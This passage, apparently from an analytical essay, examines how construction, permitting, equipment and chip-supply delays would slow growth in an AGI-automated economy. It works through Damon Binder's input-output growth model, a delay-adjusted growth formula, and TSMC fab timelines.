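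The first two gains may overlap, since a top firm may be ahead partly because it hires better workers. Such firms also tend to own better machines, which AI advice can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by choosing a less extreme standard for firms than for workers. Their top worker is about one in 700, a level an average person may not reach even with constant guidance. Some workers would also refuse to let an AI watch them all day.

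The third gain depends on training and equipment. An office worker can quickly learn to carry materials, but becoming a good electrician takes years. AI teaching might shorten that. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require more cranes, welding machines and steel. A turbine factory that lacks castings would produce very few extra turbines even if its labour productivity rose tenfold.

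Some evidence from construction supports large gains from better organisation. If workers are idle for 75% of their hours, as American nuclear workers once reported, eliminating all that idle time would quadruple their output. A threefold gain is therefore believable at a very badly run site, but much less so at one that already runs well.

Excellent builders are up to about twice as fast as typical ones, well short of a tenfold gain. Exyte's American fabs take twice as long to build as its Taiwanese ones, Vogtle's reactors took about 1.75 times as long as the average Chinese reactor, and xAI's rivals took 1.5 to 2 times as long as xAI to build data centres of a similar size. AI may eventually beat the best human builders, but the evidence best supports a roughly twofold gain.

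Higher output also need not shorten lead times. If AI let an economy build ten times as many factories at once, each could take just as long as before. A buyer waiting in the queue would benefit from the extra output, but the owner of a single new plant might notice little difference. The tenfold estimate has no date, so it doesn't directly contradict the engineer's forecast for chips. A tenfold increase over 20 years is growth of 12% a year, and over five years it is 58% a year.

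### How much of the total would go

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 55 months from announcement to volume production. The table's two right-hand columns are rough judgements of how long a similar project would take if officials kept their current procedures and the tools arrived on time.

| Stage | Actual (months) | AI does office and engineering work | AI also controls capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
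| Announcement to start of construction | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Construction to first tools | 20 | 16 | 9 |
| First tools to volume production | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 37 | 25 |

The project would run about 1.5 times as fast in the first case and 2.2 times as fast in the second. The last stage could hardly take less than 10 months with today's process, because three full cycles of wafers take nine months. TSMC already plans to spend only a year on that stage at its second Arizona fab, so not all of the saving would be due to AI.

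In the second case, the building would be ready for its first tools 15 months after the announcement. EUV machines take 15 to 26 months to arrive, so the building could stand empty for up to 11 months. Robots on site would then save less time than the table suggests, and the owner would gain more from robots at ASML's suppliers.

The final table gives similar judgements for each kind of delay at large plants in general.

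| Delay | AI does office and engineering work | AI also controls capable robots | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Shrinks from months or years to weeks | Prototypes and site surveys get faster too | Tests of new components, the owner's choices |
| Permit documents | Shrink to days or weeks once the data exist | Little further change | Seasonal wildlife surveys, expert checks |
| Official decisions | Shrink a little, or a lot if governments change the rules | No further change | Comment periods, hearings, lawsuits, politics |
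| Equipment queues | Shrink modestly as factories use their machines better | Shrink a lot, but only after factories expand | Scarce parts and materials, time to build new capacity |
| Site labour | Shrinks by perhaps a fifth, more at badly run sites | Could fall by half or more | Crowding, steps that depend on each other |
| Commissioning | Engineers find faults sooner | Repairs and adjustments get faster | Endurance tests, staged start-up |
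| Ramp | Fewer and better experiments | Faster installation and maintenance of tools | About three months for each full cycle of wafers |

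## How much would the remaining delays slow an automated economy?

If AI and robots did all the work, an economy using today's production methods might double its output in a little over a year. Construction delays would account for only a few months of that. They would matter much more at the start, before the economy had enough factories that make machines. Electricity output would take about four years to double for the first time.

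These estimates come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises his argument for general readers, and his longer essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the calculations. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology.

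### What the model calculates

Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. He replaces workers with robots and computers, which the economy has to make like any other equipment, and puts all output back into production.

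With a single product, the calculation is simple:

growth rate = surplus per dollar of output ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output

Suppose each dollar of output uses up 55 cents of materials and worn-out equipment, and producing a dollar of output per year requires 57 cents' worth of machines and buildings (both numbers are invented). That leaves 45 cents to invest, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.57 = 0.79 a year. This rate compounds continuously, so output after a year would be e^0.79, or about 2.2, times as large. Output would double in 0.69 ÷ 0.79 = 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months.

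With about 400 industries, Binder looks for the mix that lets all of them grow at the same rate without any running short of inputs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate. For the 2017 US tables, the latest detailed set, that rate is also 0.79.

That figure assumes that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. At today's working hours, the rate is 0.56 and output doubles in 15 months. The figure also assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots ten times as expensive and increasing the computing needed tenfold cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. That is still very fast growth, but these changes slow it more than most of the construction delays Binder considers, although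 he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly.

Economies don't grow like this today because new factories would have nobody to staff them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, far more of the output could go into expansion.

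The method has a good record on smaller changes. In 1945, its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies it to a much larger change. Machinery makes up 1% of US output now and would make up 17% in his fastest-growing economy, so the amounts of steel or electricity that each industry needs might change. The result doesn't seem specific to the United States, though. With coarser data and free labour, the rate is 0.54 for the US, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France.

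The model gives a maximum rather than a forecast. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode from the research group Forethought. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the episode on a forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables don't show whether AI will be able to do all physical work or whether governments will let it.

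### Adding a delay to the formula

Now suppose that new capital takes L years to start working. The capital that starts working today came from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate. If capital yields output at rate a, then:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Because g is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With a = 0.79 and a delay of half a year, guessing g = 0.59 gives 0.79 × e^(−0.295) = 0.59, which matches. The table compares this formula with Binder's full model, in which the delay applies only to buildings and other structures.

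| Delay | One-sector growth rate | Doubling time | Full model, structures only | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 22 months | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 31 months | – | – |

A two-year delay therefore adds less than a year to the doubling time. Waiting matters less when growth is slower, which partly offsets the effect of the delay. Growth slows less in the full model than in the one-sector formula because structures are only about half of the capital. Applying the delay to half of the capital in the one-sector formula gives 0.45 for a two-year delay, close to the full model's 0.49.

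Small differences in growth compound, so if these rates could last for ten years, an economy with a six-month delay for structures would end up almost seven times as large as one with a two-year delay.

Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. Without a delay, doubling the output from each unit of capital doubles the growth rate. With a four-year delay, the same doubling raises the one-sector growth rate by only 36%, from 0.27 to 0.37. Halving the delay to two years would raise the rate slightly more.

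*The AI Industrial Explosion* also accounts for costlier mining and the replacement of fossil fuels. With those costs, a one-month delay for equipment and a six-month delay for structures, the growth rate is 0.59 per year and output doubles in 1.2 years. When Binder also includes consumption, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. His later article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Halving the growth rate without delays, 0.79, gives a similar figure, so the article probably leaves out the delays. Adding a six-month delay to the one-sector formula gives 25 months for the same economy.

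### Why the delay is about half the construction time

L in the formula is the average time that capital sits unused, which is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes a year to build and the owner spends evenly over that year, the first steel sits unused for a year and the last machine for almost no time, so the average is about six months. A six-month delay in the table therefore corresponds to a one-year build, and a two-year delay to a build of nearly four years.

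The rule slightly underestimates the effective delay for slow projects in a fast-growing economy, because the earliest spending could have grown the most elsewhere. The exact calculation uses the formula for interest during construction, with the growth rate in place of the interest rate. For a four-year build in an economy growing at 0.49 a year, it gives an effective delay of 2.3 years instead of 2.

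A bigger problem is that the rule leaves out commissioning and ramp-up, when all the capital is idle. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, the first tools arrived about 20 months after construction began, and volume production came two years after that. If TSMC spent the building money evenly over those 20 months, the money was idle for an average of 10 months during construction and another 24 afterward, or almost three years. Tools that arrived evenly over the next two years would have been idle for a year on average, compared with the one month that Binder's main estimate allows for equipment. His estimate suits an ordinary factory much better than a fab.

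### How realistic are the assumptions?

In a more detailed version of the model, Binder gives each industry its own delays and adds commissioning time for complex plants such as fabs. He then assumes that AI eliminates permitting time and cuts physical work to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated. He also leaves out manufacturers' backlogs, so for a large transformer he counts the three months it takes to make one but not the years a buyer may spend in the queue. The resulting growth rate is 0.68, close to the 0.63 that the simpler version gives for similar delays.

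Ignoring permits is more reasonable than it sounds, because an application ties up hardly any steel or machinery. In a steadily growing economy, owners could apply years before they needed to build, but they would have to apply for plants that the economy didn't need yet. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, if a permit took three years, owners would have to apply when the economy was a sixth of the size it would be when construction began. If investors waited to see the returns from one expansion before starting the next, as Epoch AI expects AI companies' investors to do, the whole permit time would delay growth.

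Binder accepts that regulation will slow things down, but he argues that competition will limit the effect. If one US state bans the robots, the factories can move to another. That works for factories and data centres, but not for a power line that has to cross a particular state, and the new factories would still need the line's electricity.

The assumption of fast construction has only a modest effect on the growth rate. Binder cites Tesla's 168-day build in Shanghai, but his main estimate uses a delay equivalent to a year of construction. If every factory took two years, the growth rate in the full model with no equipment delay would fall from 0.68 to 0.60, adding about two months to the doubling time.

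Construction delays matter more for the choice of power stations. In the version without them, an all-nuclear grid supports a growth rate of 0.50 by 2030, compared with 0.45 for solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Even a Chinese reactor takes about six years to build, so its capital is tied up for around three years on average before the reactor starts producing power, compared with six months for a solar farm built in a year. Counting those delays could easily reverse the ranking, although four hours of storage is too little to run a whole grid on solar power.

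Leaving out backlogs makes sense once factories can expand as fast as demand, because a waiting order uses no materials or labour and the wait gets shorter as output rises. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would take almost six years to fill its 116 GW of turbine orders and reservations. If its output doubled every year, it would reach 160 GW a year after three years and could then clear a backlog of the same size in less than nine months.

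But GE Vernova can't double its output in a year now, partly because its suppliers need time to make more castings and forgings. If a shortage of castings meant building a new foundry first, the foundry could take one to two years, the turbine another one to two, and site work after delivery another one and a half to two. The first extra electricity would then arrive after three and a half to six years. Robots could shorten each step, but buyers would still have to wait for the new foundry to open. The growth formula leaves out the delay that a backlog causes in these first years.

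### Are chips the slowest part?

Some critics think advanced chips would hold back an automated economy, because chipmaking is unusually complicated and depends on equipment with long lead times. The Samsung engineer's essay, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, implies doubling times far longer than Binder's. At 14% annual growth, advanced chip capacity doubles in 5.3 years. The engineer's 20% to 30% boost from AI would cut that to between 4.1 and 4.5 years. For chips of all kinds, the boost would shorten the doubling time from about ten years to eight or eight and a half.

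The engineer also thinks chipmakers would test robots for months before trusting them with repairs, because a robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses. This testing would slow the use of robots in working fabs but not on construction sites.

Binder replies to the critics that the engineer's forecast is about how quickly the chip industry can grow from existing plants over the next two or three years, whereas Binder's maximum rate is for an economy that has already shifted its resources towards what makes growth possible. In that economy, a slow industry can keep up if it is larger and starts building earlier.

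Suppose 5% of the economy's capital takes three years to become useful and the rest takes six months (the shares are invented). If the cost of waiting is averaged over both kinds of capital, the one-sector formula gives a growth rate of 0.53 a year, compared with 0.59 if everything took six months. The doubling time rises from 14 months to 16. A long delay in a small industry therefore slows growth only a little, as long as companies plan for it. In the first years, though, nobody will have started the extra fabs early enough.

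How many chips the economy needs is also very uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its figure on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. If each server uses about 12 kilowatts and does the thinking of 130 workers, a gigawatt of servers could do the thinking of 11 million workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing power as his middle estimate, the same gigawatt would do the thinking of only about 110,000 workers, and chips could limit growth for years.

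Binder is sceptical that chips would be the bottleneck, but he hasn't studied them in detail. His model of the transition groups the economy into 71 sectors, so it could miss a shortage of a few specialised machines within one of them. The critics say that the answer depends on whether a lot of money can quickly expand such a complicated industry, and that chips might start to limit growth only after several doublings.

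ASML's plans suggest that the next few years needn't be as slow as the engineer expects. Going from about 65 EUV machines in 2026 to 110 in 2028 would mean growing annual output at a rate that doubles it in about 2.6 years, without AGI. The total number of machines in use will grow more slowly, because most of them are already in fabs. Even 2.6 years is more than twice Binder's doubling time for the whole economy, so chipmaking would have to speed up a lot to keep pace. The objection is strongest for the first few years and for AI that needs a lot of computing, and much weaker as a limit on long-run growth.

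### How long the first doubling takes

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at the maximum rate. Binder models the shift to making more machines by imagining a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. He estimates that if AGI arrived today, electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Electricity grows more slowly than most industries because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital.

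Delays have a much larger effect here than on steady growth. Without any construction delay, his model doubles electricity output in 2.4 years. A delay of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment raises the doubling time to roughly four years. In the steady economy, a six-month delay for structures adds only about two months to each doubling. The effect is larger here because the early steps depend on one another. The economy has to build machine-tool factories before it can make much equipment for power stations, and it needs that equipment before it can generate more electricity.

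At first, consumption slows growth less than the delays do. If people invest half of the economy's output and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3 years. With 30% invested and an average delay of one year, the first doubling takes just under seven years.

These times run from when AI can do every job, and they assume a planner who knows what the economy will need. Real investors would make mistakes, and some would wait for proof of demand. Binder expects them to bid up the prices of machinery and construction labour, so physical goods could become more expensive in the first years. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. But if AI-directed human labour had already raised output tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar think it could, the transition would start with many more machines.

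Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but less well for scarce skills that take years of practice, such as winding transformer coils. Retraining people for those skills would add another delay in the early years, when the economy would have had the least time to prepare.

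The supply of robots probably wouldn't be the bottleneck. In Binder's transition model, the economy has about 20 million robots after four years. He compares this with Denain and Rivière's study of robot parts, which he reads as showing that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. A total of 20 million by the fourth year is therefore ambitious but not far-fetched.

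For the longer run, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of about a year and cites several consistent estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's work for Forethought. This agreement only modestly supports the figure, because all of these estimates assume full automation. For robots to double every year, the supply of reducers, chips and electricity would have to double every year too. By Binder's own estimate, electricity supply wouldn't grow that fast in the first six years.
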